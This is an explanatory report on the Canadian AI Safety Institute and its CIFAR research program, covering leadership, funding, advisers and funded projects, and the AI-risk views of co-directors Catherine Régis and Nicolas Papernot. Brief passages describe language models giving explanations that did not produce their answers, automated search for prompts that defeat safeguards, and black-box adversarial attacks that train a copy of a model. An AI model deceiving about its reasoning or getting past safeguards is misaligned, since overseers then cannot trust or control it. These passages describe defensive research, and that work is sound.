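# The Canadian AI Safety Institute and its CIFAR research program: who leads them and what they say about AI risk

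## What the Canadian AI Safety Institute is and who runs it

The Canadian AI Safety Institute (CAISI) is the Canadian government's institute for studying the risks of advanced artificial intelligence and ways to reduce them. It is part of Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada (ISED), the federal department for industry and science policy, and does its research through two partners. The Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR), a research organization outside government, funds projects that researchers propose. The National Research Council (NRC), the government's own research organization, carries out projects that serve government priorities.

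Two professors, the legal scholar Catherine Régis and the computer scientist Nicolas Papernot, co-direct the CIFAR part of the institute, called the CAISI Research Program. They do not head the institute itself, which answers to a minister through ISED's senior officials. The United States Center for AI Standards and Innovation, also abbreviated CAISI, is a different body.

The Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute says on its website that it aims to advance the science of AI safety so that governments can understand the risks of advanced systems and act on them. Those risks include impersonation and fraud using AI-generated text, images, audio or video, and systems that "may be dangerous or hinder human oversight".

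### How the institute came about

Hemmadi (2024), in *Canada just launched its own AI safety institute*, traces the idea to the AI Safety Summit that the United Kingdom hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The British and American governments announced safety institutes there, and François-Philippe Champagne, then Canada's Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, signalled in an interview that he was interested in one too. The federal budget of April 2024 provided $50 million over five years for the institute, about 2 percent of a $2.4 billion package for AI. About $2 billion of the package was for computing capacity, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2026), a briefing that officials write to help a minister answer questions in the House of Commons.

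Champagne launched the institute in Montréal on 12 November 2024. Governments had announced the International Network of AI Safety Institutes at a summit in Seoul that May, and it held its first meeting, in San Francisco, eight days after the launch. Canada took part as a founding member, according to ISED's *Question Period Note* (2024). ISED's *Question Period Note* (2025) lists ten members: Canada, the United States, the United Kingdom, the European Union, France, Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Australia and Kenya. CAISI and its Australian counterpart jointly lead the network's research on synthetic content, and CAISI hosted the third in-person meeting, in Vancouver.

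Canada also has agreements with individual countries. It signed a $1 million partnership with the UK AI Security Institute in July 2025 to fund research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as people intend. The two governments renewed their cooperation in London on 13 October 2026, according to ISED's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026). A memorandum with Australia also covers AI safety.

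### The office, CIFAR and the NRC

An office inside ISED coordinates the institute. The Government of Canada's *Canada launches Canadian Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute* (2024) lists two tasks for this office at the launch, overseeing the research agenda and dealing with international partners. ISED's later briefings describe its work as policy coordination and international engagement and don't mention the research agenda. The change in wording may mean little, but a good part of the agenda is set outside the office, because the CIFAR program has its own Research Council, which sets priorities for the projects it funds.

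ISED pays CIFAR under a contribution agreement, a contract through which a federal department funds an outside organization for an agreed purpose. Hemmadi reported the sum as $27 million, as did Lowey (2025) in *Canadian AI Safety Institute aims to build community of researchers*. That leaves $23 million of the $50 million for the ISED office and the NRC's projects, and the launch announcement contains no breakdown of that remainder.

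The NRC belongs to the federal government and takes part in the institute under a memorandum of understanding. The government chooses the subjects for the NRC's projects. The launch announcement gives cybersecurity and joint work with other countries' safety institutes as examples, and Mitch Davies, as the NRC's president, promised projects "crucial to government priorities". In the CIFAR stream, researchers propose the questions and experts choose among them.

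CAISI funds research and informs policy but has no regulatory authority, as Lowey reported in February 2025. It cannot force a company to hand over a model or delay a release, and it cannot impose fines. Its mandate has included testing AI models from the start, but on the day of the launch a senior official told Hemmadi that Ottawa had not yet decided which risks to test for, or whether it would seek to examine systems before their release. CAISI has to rely on developers to submit models voluntarily, as the British and American institutes did. The British institute had trouble getting access even after eight major developers had agreed to cooperate.

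The government planned for CAISI to work alongside other measures, and at the launch it presented the institute together with the proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act (AIDA), which would have set legal rules for AI, and a voluntary code of conduct for companies that develop or manage generative AI. AIDA lapsed in January 2025 when Prime Minister Justin Trudeau prorogued Parliament. The code had 46 signatories by March 2025, according to ISED's *Canada moves toward safe and responsible artificial intelligence* (2025), and the same 46 in June 2026. Privacy law, criminal law and sector-specific rules apply to AI, but Mark Schaan, ISED's associate deputy minister, told senators in February 2026 that Canada did not yet have a general statute specific to AI, according to the Senate of Canada's *Evidence* (2026). Canada therefore has no general AI regulator to act if CAISI finds that a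 model is dangerous.

### Who leads at each level

Evan Solomon, the Minister of Artificial Intelligence and Digital Innovation, is now responsible for CAISI. ISED briefed Champagne on the institute in 2024 and has briefed Solomon since 2025. Solomon was still in the post when he renewed the British partnership in October 2026. Mélanie Joly, the Minister of Industry, also works in the field and is quoted in the announcement of the national AI strategy by the Prime Minister of Canada (2026).

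Schaan is the senior official who speaks for the institute in public. Prime Minister Mark Carney directed him in July 2025 to support the AI minister directly at the deputy level, and he became associate deputy minister in October, according to the biography in *Federal Executive Briefing on Canada's Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, an event page from the technology industry association TECHNATION. He is a career public servant with a doctorate in social policy from Oxford. He told the House of Commons ethics committee that he had developed Canada's first regulatory approach to AI while running an ISED policy branch (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #26 for Access to Information, Privacy and Ethics*). In a short account of CAISI to the Senate, he put its initial funding at $50 million and said its work covered deepfakes, cyber capabilities, malicious uses and alignment.

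Assistant deputy ministers usually sit between a department's deputy minister and its working offices. Alexandra Dostal held such a post in October 2025, as senior assistant deputy minister for ISED's Strategic Policy Sector. Internet Society Canada's *AI Infrastructure & Governance Policy in Canada* (2025) lists her as keynote speaker. Her title makes it plausible that the CAISI office reported to her, but does not prove it.

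CAISI's website does not name the head of the office. It describes the institute as led by ISED and lists a shared mailbox as the only contact. ISED's briefings on the institute for Champagne and Solomon do not name a head either, though they describe its structure, partners and projects in some detail. Anyone who needs the name would have to write to the mailbox or try the federal government's staff directory.

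One trade publication almost certainly misidentifies Elissa Strome as CAISI's first executive director. *Canada Launches National AI Safety Institute to Address Risks and Build Trust* (Werner, 2024), in an update dated September 2025, says the government appointed Strome, "formerly of CIFAR", to the post in February 2025. But Strome is executive director of the Pan-Canadian Artificial Intelligence Strategy at CIFAR. Lowey identified her by that title on 12 February 2025. The Logic, the business news site for which Hemmadi writes, also used it when covering the March renewal of the government's AI advisory council, and ISED uses it on its page about the institute's advisers.

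Werner's update has other errors. It says Canada joined the international network in early 2025, but Canada was a founding member in November 2024. It says the first CIFAR-funded projects started in 2026, but ISED records ten that the program announced in June 2025. It also reports a revival of AIDA in spring 2025, but ISED's June 2026 briefing doesn't mention one, and the planned legislation it describes concerns privacy and online safety. The mistake about Strome most likely arose because she joined the CIFAR program's Research Council in February 2025 and was already executive director of something else.

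### The Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group

A panel of outside advisers, the Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group, also advises the institute and its minister. Its chair is Yoshua Bengio, the Montréal computer scientist who shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's top prize, and leads the International AI Safety Report. ISED dates the group to February 2025; the government announced it on 6 March, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute, a University of Toronto research institute with two people on the panel. The group is part of the larger Advisory Council on Artificial Intelligence, which has advised the government since 2019.

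ISED publishes the group's terms of reference in *Safe and Secure AI Advisory Group*. The members advise the minister and CAISI on the latest safety research, emerging risks, CAISI's priorities, standards and good practice in AI governance, and developments abroad. They meet every six to eight weeks, normally by video. Individual members are unpaid and serve for two years, which the minister can extend by two more. The first terms end in early 2027 unless the minister renews them. Other members sit on the panel because of their jobs and may represent their organizations. Any member with a conflict of interest must step aside, and the minutes record it.

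The group does not decide on projects or funding, and it is less independent than its membership might suggest. The minister appoints the members and picks one of them as chair. ISED acts as the secretariat and may direct the program of work. If the government asks the group for a report, both the group and ISED must approve the text before publication. These arrangements are ordinary for a government advisory panel, but they mean that the group would need ISED's consent to issue a public warning, though members may speak for themselves.

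Parts of the page, including parts of the biographies, are out of date. The terms of reference give the power of appointment to the Minister of Innovation, Science and Industry, a title that Champagne held but that neither Solomon nor Joly holds. Bengio's biography lists him as scientific director of Mila, the AI institute he founded in Montréal, but *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) identifies Hugo Larochelle as Mila's chief scientific officer. The biography also leaves out LawZero, the nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025 to build AI systems that are safe by design.

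Apart from Bengio and Strome, the page lists eight members:

- Jeff Clune of the University of British Columbia
- David Duvenaud and David Lie of the University of Toronto
- Golnoosh Farnadi and Joelle Pineau of McGill University
- Deval Pandya of the Vector Institute in Toronto
- Adam White of the University of Alberta, who is also scientific director of Amii, the AI institute in Edmonton
- Deborah Raji, who works on auditing and accountability at the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights

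Several have worked for AI developers. Duvenaud, for instance, spent a year and a half leading a team at Anthropic that tested models for alignment.

### The June 2026 funding

On 4 June 2026 Carney launched a new national AI strategy, *AI for All*, which includes another $50 million for CAISI. According to ISED's *Canada's National Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, the money is meant to help the institute track emerging risks, advance technical research and carry out "transparent evaluations of AI models". The strategy also includes $130 million for commercialization programs at the national AI institutes and $700 million to give smaller companies access to computing power.

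The strategy mixes new commitments with old ones, such as sums from the 2025 budget, and does not make clear whether the $50 million is new. The best evidence that it is new is a briefing ISED prepared for Solomon four days after the launch, in which officials wrote of "an additional $50 million" for CAISI and listed the $50 million from Budget 2024 separately. If the money is new, the government has now promised the institute $100 million in all.

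The period over which CAISI will receive its second grant is unknown. ISED gives a number of years for some other items in the strategy, such as $50 million over five years to modernize the federal Job Bank, but not for this one. Carney's announcement uses the phrase "over the next five years" for the strategy as a whole, which doesn't establish how quickly CAISI will receive its share. The original grant averages $10 million a year, but no annual figure is available for the second. The strategy also doesn't divide the second grant among the ISED office, CIFAR and the NRC.

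The strategy also adds no power to compel developers to submit their models. It commits Canada to "proactively work with frontier AI companies", so the evaluations will still depend on what those companies agree to share and on what CAISI can learn from models already public.

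## How the CIFAR research program is led and what it funds

CIFAR appointed Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot co-directors of the program on 12 December 2024, a month after the government launched CAISI. They chair the program's Research Council and provide its scientific leadership, according to CIFAR's own announcement, *Nicolas Papernot and Catherine Régis appointed Co-Directors of the CAISI Research Program* (Brooks, 2024).

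Régis is a full professor of law at the Université de Montréal and a member of Mila. She works on global AI governance, human rights and the regulation of AI in health care. Papernot is an assistant professor at the University of Toronto and a member of the Vector Institute. He has posts in engineering, computer science and law, and studies the privacy and security of machine learning. Both hold Canada CIFAR AI Chairs, research positions that CIFAR funds under the national AI strategy.

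The two co-directors very probably still lead the program in late 2026, but the firm evidence ends in the spring. Brooks (2026), in *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*, quoted both as co-directors on 19 February. A later copy of CIFAR's program page, on the grant-listing site Granted AI, lists one co-director from Vector and one from Mila but doesn't name them. The copy dates from 28 March 2026 or later, because it includes the headline of an announcement CIFAR made that day.

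### The Research Council

CIFAR named the Council's nine other members on 3 February 2025. They are, according to Brooks (2025), in *CAISI Research Program at CIFAR announces council membership*:

- Alyssa Lefaivre Škopac and Geoffrey Rockwell of Amii
- Benjamin Prud'homme and Reihaneh Rabbany of Mila
- Sheila McIlraith and Deval Pandya of the Vector Institute
- Joel Martin of the NRC
- Elissa Strome of CIFAR
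- Mathias Lécuyer of the University of British Columbia

Counting the co-directors, eight of the eleven come from the three national AI institutes. Martin holds the government's only seat. Strome and Pandya help steer the research program and also advise on the whole institute as members of the minister's advisory group.

According to CIFAR's recruitment notice, the Council meets monthly over Zoom and members receive a small annual honorarium. In December 2024 Brooks wrote that the Council would "set priorities and make funding decisions", but the recruitment notice and the membership announcement describe it as a body that advises CIFAR. Most likely the Council chooses the projects and CIFAR, which holds the agreement with ISED, formally awards the money.

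The Council's first guide to priorities was Bengio's International AI Safety Report, a review of the evidence on advanced AI. Brooks (2024) called it the "initial roadmap" in *Government of Canada announces Canadian AI Safety Institute*. When the full report came out in January 2025, Hemmadi (2025) wrote that the program's first projects would deal with identifying AI-generated content, training language models on machine-generated data, and privacy in fields such as health care.

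By October 2025, applicants proposed their own research questions but also had to explain how their work addressed CAISI's priorities, which included synthetic content, alignment and better ways to assess and oversee risk. The scoring criteria did not include this requirement.

### Catalyst Grants

Catalyst Grants are small awards for new and risky ideas. The first call closed on 27 February 2025 and typically offered $100,000 for up to one year. CIFAR announced ten awards on 4 June. Each project received $100,000 for a year and could support up to two postdoctoral researchers, according to Brooks (2025), in *CIFAR announces first AI safety Catalyst Grants under new national program*.

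All ten teams included at least one Canada CIFAR AI Chair, so the first round mostly funded researchers CIFAR already supported. One grant went to McIlraith, who sits on the Council, and another to Bengio. Brooks does not report whether McIlraith stepped aside when the Council considered her proposal. Such overlaps are hard to avoid in a small field, but they make it important to know how the Council handles conflicts of interest.

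A language model can give a plausible reason for an answer even when that reason didn't produce it. Bengio's project addresses this by using generative flow networks to propose hidden reasons behind a statement, then evaluating how accurate those reasons are. These networks learn to sample many candidate answers in proportion to how well each one scores. Bengio hopes to turn the method into a guardrail that monitors AI agents.

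Gauthier Gidel, also of Mila and the Université de Montréal, is looking for faster ways to find weaknesses in language models. Researchers can calculate small changes to a picture that cause an image classifier to mislabel it. Gidel is adapting such methods to text so that a program can search automatically for prompts that defeat a model's safeguards. Developers could use the results to test a model and train it to resist similar attacks.

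At the University of Toronto, Alán Aspuru-Guzik is designing safeguards for chemistry laboratories that run experiments with little human help. His design has a physical recorder modeled on an airplane's black box, a group of AI agents that watch for safety problems, and a "digital twin" (a computer model that tracks the laboratory's conditions).

CIPHER, a project by Matthew Taylor of the University of Alberta and Brian McQuinn of the University of Regina, is meant to detect foreign interference. It combines the judgment of human experts with software that analyzes several kinds of media, and the team plans to give it to civil society groups around the world. The tool was still in development in January 2026, according to *A Year of Impact for AI Safety in Canada* (Davidson, 2026), CIFAR's summary of the program's first annual report.

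CIFAR changed the terms for the second round. It opened a call on 3 October 2025 for projects led by researchers in the social sciences and humanities, and offered up to $70,000 a year for up to two years. The call document, CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025), sets out the process in detail. One or two lead investigators with faculty posts at Canadian universities submitted a project description of up to seven pages by 14 November. The Council and outside experts then scored each proposal:

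- potential societal impact, 35 percent
- originality and significance, 25 percent
- the applicants' research record, 15 percent
- feasibility, 15 percent
- the mix of disciplines on the team, 10 percent

Winners could spend no more than 20 percent of a project's costs on computing. For the largest grants, that is $14,000 a year, which is enough for experiments on existing models but far too little to train a large one. Winners must report to CIFAR after the first year and again within 45 days of finishing, and present their findings to the Council.

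CIFAR announced eight funded projects on 28 March 2026, having expected to fund up to six. *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026) lists a Canada CIFAR AI Chair on only two of the eight teams. Lead investigators had to be social scientists or humanists, which is probably the main reason so few teams include a Chair.

Several of the new projects study persuasion and trust. Semra Sevi and Can Mekik of the University of Toronto are running a survey experiment in several waves with a nationally representative sample of voters. They compare people who talk to a chatbot once with people who return to it, and test whether familiarity or personalized messages do more to change political attitudes. Michael Inzlicht, also at Toronto, is studying chatbots that express empathy in health care. He uses signal detection theory, which distinguishes between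 how well people tell good advice from bad and how readily they accept advice in general. A sympathetic tone could make people readier to accept advice without making them better at judging it.

Another team, led by Jesse Perla of the University of British Columbia, is working out how regulators might certify an AI system for a particular professional role, as they license people in medicine or finance.

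### Solution Networks

Solution Networks pay larger teams to build something people can use. CIFAR announced the first call on 4 March 2025 and accepted expressions of interest until 15 April. Each project could receive up to $700,000 over two or three years. On 19 November, CIFAR announced two winners, each receiving $700,000 over two years, according to *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025).

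A network has two co-directors and up to four other core members. Under CIFAR's general terms for these networks, each co-director receives $60,000 a year, each other member receives $25,000, and the network as a whole receives up to $60,000 for the direct costs of its work. A full team would therefore receive up to $280,000 a year, including $220,000 for its members. If the safety networks follow the same terms, a full team would use up to $560,000 of each award over two years, leaving at least $140,000 for meetings and other support.

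Ebrahim Bagheri of the University of Toronto and Maura Grossman of the University of Waterloo lead the network on synthetic evidence in courts. Forging a video or document used to take money and time, but AI tools have made it quick. Lawyers and people who represent themselves also submit documents written with chatbots, and some of these contain invented material. Hiring an expert to examine every suspicious item would cost too much, so the team plans a free, open-source tool that anyone in the court system can use to flag doubtful content.

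Grossman wants a tool that "knows when it's not sure about its output". This matters especially in court, where a confident but wrong result could discredit authentic evidence or help a forgery pass as real.

The second network, led by Laleh Seyyed-Kalantari of York University and Blessing Ogbuokiri of Brock University, works on dialect bias. Language models trained mostly on standard English often misclassify Nigerian Pidgin, which more than 140 million people speak, as toxic or offensive. Platforms that rely on these models may remove harmless posts. The team is building tests for bias and safety in Pidgin and tools to reduce the errors. A network of citizens in Nigeria will help evaluate the data and models. The International Development Research Centre, a federal agency that funds research in developing countries, shares the cost.

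CIFAR may have held another call for networks in 2026. Memorial University's *Funding Tracker* lists one with a deadline of 21 April 2026, for up to three networks in two streams, one on synthetic content and one on AI safety in the Global South. But CIFAR's page on the networks lists only the 2025 call, and the two streams match the two networks it funded that year, so the university may have reused the description from the 2025 call.

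### The alignment partnership with the United Kingdom

Canada's $1 million agreement with the UK AI Security Institute, made in July 2025, works differently from CIFAR's own competitions. The British institute runs the Alignment Project, an international fund for alignment research whose backers include Amazon Web Services, Anthropic and the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences. Partners had committed $29 million in all, according to BetaKit's *Canada’s AI safety institute pledges $1 million to UK counterpart*.

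CAISI contributes up to $1 million through CIFAR, all for research in Canada (Davidson, 2025, *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative*). Researchers applied to the British institute by 10 September 2025 and could ask for up to £1 million (about $1.8 million). The fund also offered computing credits and advice from the institute's alignment and control teams.

CIFAR announced four Canadian projects on 19 February 2026. It is unclear how much say the Research Council had in choosing them. Each project receives $165,000 for one year, less than a tenth of the fund's ceiling, and may be funded for a second. The first year costs $660,000 in total, which leaves $340,000 of the Canadian money, enough to fund only two of the four for a second year at the same rate.

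Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta has one of the four grants, for measuring very rare failures. If a model gives a dangerous answer once in a million prompts, a developer who tries 10,000 prompts has about a 99 percent chance of seeing no failure. With millions of users, the same model would fail regularly. Jiang plans to apply statistical tools made for rare events. One common tool of this type, importance sampling, concentrates the tests where failure is more likely and then corrects the estimate for the uneven sampling.

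Her colleague Linglong Kong asks whether further training can reliably correct a model that starts to misbehave after release, or whether developers need more fundamental safeguards. Zhijing Jin, in Toronto, uses game theory to look for provable limits on misbehavior when several AI agents work together. Yonatan Kahn, also in Toronto, generates simulated particle-physics data. Because he knows the rules that produced the data, he can check whether a model has learned those rules or only surface patterns.

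### How much of the $27 million the awards account for

At the maximum amounts set in the first funding calls, ten Catalyst Grants would cost $1 million and two Solution Networks would cost $1.4 million. The total of $2.4 million is about 9 percent of CIFAR's $27 million and matches the amount Davidson gives for 2025. CAISI's share may be slightly lower because the dialect network also has outside funding.

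The awards of early 2026 bring the number of projects to 24:

| Round | Announced | Projects | Maximum cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| First Catalyst Grants | June 2025 | 10 | $1.00 million |
| Solution Networks | November 2025 | 2 | $1.40 million |
| Alignment Project | February 2026 | 4 | $1.00 million |
| Second Catalyst Grants | March 2026 | 8 | $1.12 million |
| Total | | 24 | $4.52 million |

Even at these maximums, the awards use about 17 percent of the money, leaving about $22.5 million. Part of the remainder pays for safety staff at the three national AI institutes. Hemmadi reported at the time of the launch that the $27 million would subsidize the hiring of staff scientists at all three. Amii now has a five-person team, according to *Amii Trust & Safety* (Lefaivre Škopac, 2026). Lefaivre Škopac directs the team, which includes two research scientists, an engineer and a postdoctoral fellow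 who study weaknesses in advanced models and possible safeguards.

CIFAR's summary of its 2025 report also lists work at the other two institutes among the program's achievements. Mila's AI Safety Studio is developing protections for vulnerable users of companion chatbots, and Vector tested the reliability and accuracy of 11 leading models. Neither project was among the 12 that won grants that year, which suggests the program supports them through the institutes.

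The size of these subsidies is unknown. As a rough illustration, if each of the three institutes had a team of five and each person cost an assumed $150,000 a year, the teams would cost $2.25 million a year, or $9 million over four years. That would leave about $13.5 million for later competitions, meetings and CIFAR's running costs.

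## What Catherine Régis and Nicolas Papernot say about AI risk

Régis and Papernot, who will help decide how the program spends its remaining money, approach AI risk from different fields. Régis focuses on how AI systems can harm people's rights and which laws would prevent that. Papernot studies how the systems fail, especially when someone attacks them.

Régis and Papernot both testified to the House of Commons industry committee in early 2024, about ten months before CIFAR appointed them. The committee was studying Bill C-27, which contained AIDA and a new privacy law for companies, the Consumer Privacy Protection Act. They appeared as individuals, before CAISI existed.

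### Régis: binding rules and human rights

Régis holds a research chair in health law and policy as well as her AI chair. She sat on the scientific committee for the Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, according to Mila's *Portrait de Catherine Régis*. She was an associate vice-rector at the Université de Montréal from 2021 to 2023. In January 2024 she joined the management of IVADO, a Montréal AI research consortium, where she directs social innovation and international policy (dates from IVADO's *Catherine Régis*). She also co-chaired the responsible AI working group of the Global Partnership on AI, an international body that Canada helped create in 2020, for two years.

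Régis testified on 5 February 2024, at the same hearing as Bengio. In her opening statement, recorded in openparliament.ca's *Evidence of meeting #108 for Industry, Science and Technology*, she said she had believed for five years that Canada needed a better legal framework for AI, and that the "dizzying pace" of recent advances had made her more certain. She said the framework had to be binding.

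Régis gave her reasons when questioned at the hearing, according to the House of Commons transcript. She said companies can find ways around voluntary norms and have reason to, because AI involves large economic interests and unequal power. She liked AIDA's emphasis on duties that apply before a product reaches the market. A company would have to examine its system, disclose what it found and answer for the result before anyone got hurt. Acting early matters in a field like health care, where a patient may never learn that treatment came late because a biased system ranked them too low.

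Régis asked for two main changes to the bill. The first was to make the AI and data commissioner, an official AIDA would have created to help enforce it, wholly independent of ISED. Even after amendments, the commissioner remained closely tied to the department, and Régis argued that the government's funding of AI could conflict with its role as a watchdog. She suggested giving the commissioner's office its own budget and qualified staff. The commissioner could impose fines, order companies to correct problems and recommend new regulations in an annual report, and the public could report problems directly to the office. When asked for models, she mentioned ombudsmen and the Competition Bureau.

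CAISI is also part of ISED. Her argument applies less directly to CAISI because it has no power to punish anyone, but it would apply in full if the government gave CAISI that power.

The second change Régis wanted was a legal requirement for human rights impact assessments, which examine how a system may affect particular people or groups. She also wanted companies to publish part of the results. The amended bill took rights into account in deciding which kinds of system counted as high-impact, but it was less clear that companies had to consider rights when they assessed their own systems. An assessment of software that screens job applicants might compare how often it wrongly rejects people from different groups, then record what the company changed before selling it. The Council of Europe, the European Union and UNESCO were working on similar tools that Canada could draw on.

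She saw a single statute as only one part of a "tool box" that also included ethical standards, technical standards, provincial law and defensive AI (AI systems that counter other AI systems). She favoured rules that get stricter as the risk rises, to balance protection with innovation.

When members of Parliament raised the risk of persuasion by AI, Régis said that a television advertisement is easy to recognize, but a system that knows someone's history can tailor a message to that person. She said this worried her most for children. She was also concerned about democracy, because people may see only information that confirms what they already think. She cited a CIFAR study of millions of tweets, in which Canadians were sometimes extremely positive about AI but less aware of its limits or of what it was doing in their lives.

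Jean-Denis Garon, a Bloc Québécois member, asked whether a country of Canada's size could influence the industry. Régis conceded that Canada carried less weight than the United States or China, but said it had a strong research base and a record of starting international projects. She thought clear domestic rules would make it credible abroad. By that reasoning, the lapse of AIDA in January 2025 weakened Canada's position in international talks as well as its protections at home.

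Régis returned to the international problem as co-director, in the interview that Brooks published on 12 December 2024, the day of the appointment. She said countries need to coordinate to limit market concentration, protect human rights, narrow the gap between countries that have AI and those that don't, and "define common red lines". A red line here is a use or capability that governments agree to forbid everywhere. Régis did not say which ones she had in mind. The case for joint agreement is fairly strong, since a ban in one country does little if a company can build the same system in another and offer it online. But relying on joint agreement also makes the most important limits depend on governments whose interests differ.

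In the same interview, Régis said she worked on ways to monitor AI systems and provide remedies throughout their life. Her view of safety therefore extends past launch, because some harms will occur despite precautions and people need a way to detect them and obtain redress.

### Papernot: judging a system by its worst case

Papernot moved to Canada in 2018. He has become an associate professor since his appointment as co-director, according to CleverHans, his research group's website. He also holds an international chair at Inria, the French national institute for computer science, from 2025 to 2027.

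Papernot told Brooks in December 2024 that his group tests AI in the presence of "malicious entities" to get a "worst-case perspective" on how it performs. Average scores on test questions, which developers often report, are a poor guide to security because attackers don't choose questions at random. A model that answers 99 percent of ordinary questions safely may still fail every time someone uses the right trick.

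Summarizing his work in the Steacie Prize's *Nicolas Papernot* (2025), Papernot says his group showed that an attacker can find inputs that systematically make a model give wrong answers, even without knowing anything about its internals. One way is to send the model many inputs, train a copy on its answers, find inputs that fool the copy and try them on the original. The group also showed that models can leak their training data. The danger is greater when several organizations train a model together, because the updates they exchange can reveal what was in each other's data.

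Much of Papernot's testimony on 31 January 2024, recorded in the House of Commons Standing Committee on Industry and Technology's *Evidence Number 107* (2024), was about privacy. Bill C-27 relied on de-identification, the removal or alteration of details that identify people in a dataset. Papernot said this creates "a false sense of security". The Australian state of Victoria had published public transit records after replacing each traveller's card number with a random one. Researchers found their own records by the times and places of their trips. They then identified their colleagues' numbers and could look up every other trip those colleagues had made, including visits to the doctor. AI can automate this kind of search and apply it to a large share of the people in a dataset.

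He recommended methods that protect people by controlling how analysts use their data. The best known is differential privacy, which adds random noise during the analysis so that no single person's record has much effect on the result. Adding or removing one person's record can change the probability of any given result by a factor of at most e^ε, where ε is a number that sets the limit. With ε at 0.1, that is a change of at most about 10.5 percent. An analyst can still learn how busy a station is, but almost nothing about whether a particular traveller was there.

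Papernot went further, saying that anonymizing data is impossible because someone can always re-identify it. The Victorian case doesn't prove that by itself, since each card kept one random number for all its trips, which made the trips easy to link. His more persuasive, general reason is that whoever releases the data cannot know what other people already know about the individuals in it.

#### Removing data from a trained model

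This work on privacy led Papernot to machine unlearning, the problem of removing data from a model that has already learned from it. A person may withdraw consent, or a developer may discover that some of the data was private or harmful. Deleting the original file doesn't change the model. The developer also can't find the relevant part of the model and erase it, because it was technically impossible, Papernot told the committee, to trace a prediction back to the data behind it.

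Retraining the model from the beginning without the unwanted data solves the problem, but it takes far too much computation to repeat for every request. A faster method divides the data into, say, ten parts, trains a separate model on each and combines their answers. To remove one record, the developer retrains only the model that used it, on a tenth of the data. But each model has less data to learn from and may be less accurate.

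Worst-case testing is also important for unlearning, because a chatbot may stop mentioning someone in ordinary conversation but still reveal the details to a person who knows how to ask. Papernot said in December 2024 that unlearning had become an "essential consideration" for anyone deploying large systems such as chatbots.

#### Training models on the output of other models

Papernot and his colleagues have also found that new models perform poorly when they are trained on AI-generated text or images. He compared the result to a photocopy of a photocopy.

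When models are trained on text produced by other models, rare things disappear first. Suppose a dialect appears in one of every thousand texts that a model produces. A random sample of a thousand of those texts has about a 37 percent chance of containing no example of the dialect. A model trained on a sample without the dialect cannot learn it, so its output will contain no examples for the next model to learn from. Papernot told the committee that this effect can do the most harm to groups already at risk from biased AI. A year later, as co-director, he added that repeated training on synthetic data might also make models unstable under attack.

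Later research found that keeping real data in the training set limits the decline. The problem is therefore more manageable than the photocopy comparison suggests, in which each copy is made only from the previous one. But the finding supports his request that the law cover data curation, the work of choosing and checking training data, because developers can keep real data in the set only if they know which data is real.

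#### Proving a property without revealing the model

Papernot's third line of research is relevant to a practical problem for CAISI, its dependence on developers to let it examine their models. In a February 2025 CIFAR webinar reported by Lowey, he said that cryptography could make the developer, rather than the regulator and the public, bear the cost of testing and monitoring a system.

The developer first publishes a short code that commits it to one exact version of the model without disclosing the model. It then runs an agreed test and produces a mathematical proof that this version got the stated result. A regulator can check the proof without seeing the model's inner workings, using much less computing than the developer needed to produce it. A company could no longer refuse a test by arguing that it would expose trade secrets.

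These proofs work only for properties that someone can define precisely, such as a score on a fixed test or a difference in error rates between two groups, and nobody has such a definition of "safe". They show that the developer ran the test correctly, but not that the test was a good one. A company can also decline to take part unless a law requires it.

#### His verdict on AIDA

Michelle Rempel Garner, a Conservative member, asked whether AIDA was adequate and whether Parliament could salvage it. Papernot did not think it was adequate in its current form. But he had said in his opening statement that the government's November 2023 amendments seemed to be "moving in the right direction", and he later told Garon that the bill could "be improved, of course". Another witness that day, Andrew Clement of the University of Toronto, instead wanted the government to withdraw AIDA and redraft it.

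Apart from data curation, Papernot's objections to AIDA were mostly about how systems interact. The bill concentrated on high-impact systems, but he warned against leaving the rest completely unregulated, because their outputs can feed into other systems and influence what those systems do. He also thought the bill was unclear about monitoring outputs. Several users can each obtain an output that looks harmless and combine them into something harmful.

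Papernot was also wary of explanations because the reason given for an answer may not be what produced it, a problem that Bengio's Catalyst Grant addresses. He compared this to greenwashing, since a company could use such explanations to claim misleadingly that its system is free of bias.

He pointed to the aerospace industry as a model for regulation, since it has a thorough process for reporting errors that turn up in use. AI had no clear protocol of this kind. Clement saw a difficulty with the comparison, because everyone notices when a plane crashes, but the damage from a faulty digital system may be spread across many people and hard to trace.

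Papernot put more weight on expertise and less on enforcement than Régis, who five days later called for a commissioner who could impose fines. When a member asked him whether the government should be able to ban harmful systems, he said it was more important to support responsible AI than to focus too much on penalties. He reported that private sponsors of the Vector Institute, many of them small, wanted clearer rules so they could keep innovating in Canada. He also warned that the law would have no effect if Canada had no AI industry left to regulate, and that funding for students and computing had fallen behind other countries'. His position is compatible with Régis's, since clear rules can carry fines.

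### Their joint position as co-directors

In a joint answer in the December 2024 interview, Régis and Papernot wrote that AI raises problems "at different time horizons" and that unsafe AI would be "unsustainable". In the webinar two months later, they said the program would begin with known and emerging risks, including deepfakes, misinformation, threats to privacy, bias and discrimination. It would not fund work on AI's environmental effects, because they wanted to concentrate its limited resources on safety.

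Lowey wrote that the program would focus on these risks at first "rather than the potential longer-term existential risk" that a much more intelligent AI could threaten humanity's survival. He quotes neither co-director on this point. CIFAR describes the program as covering "both short- and long-term risks" of frontier AI, so the focus described in the webinar was most likely a starting point that did not exclude later work on existential risk. Lowey's statement is not evidence of what Régis or Papernot thinks about the chance of human extinction or when AI might surpass people, because a researcher can consider a catastrophe likely and still begin with problems that are easier to observe and test.

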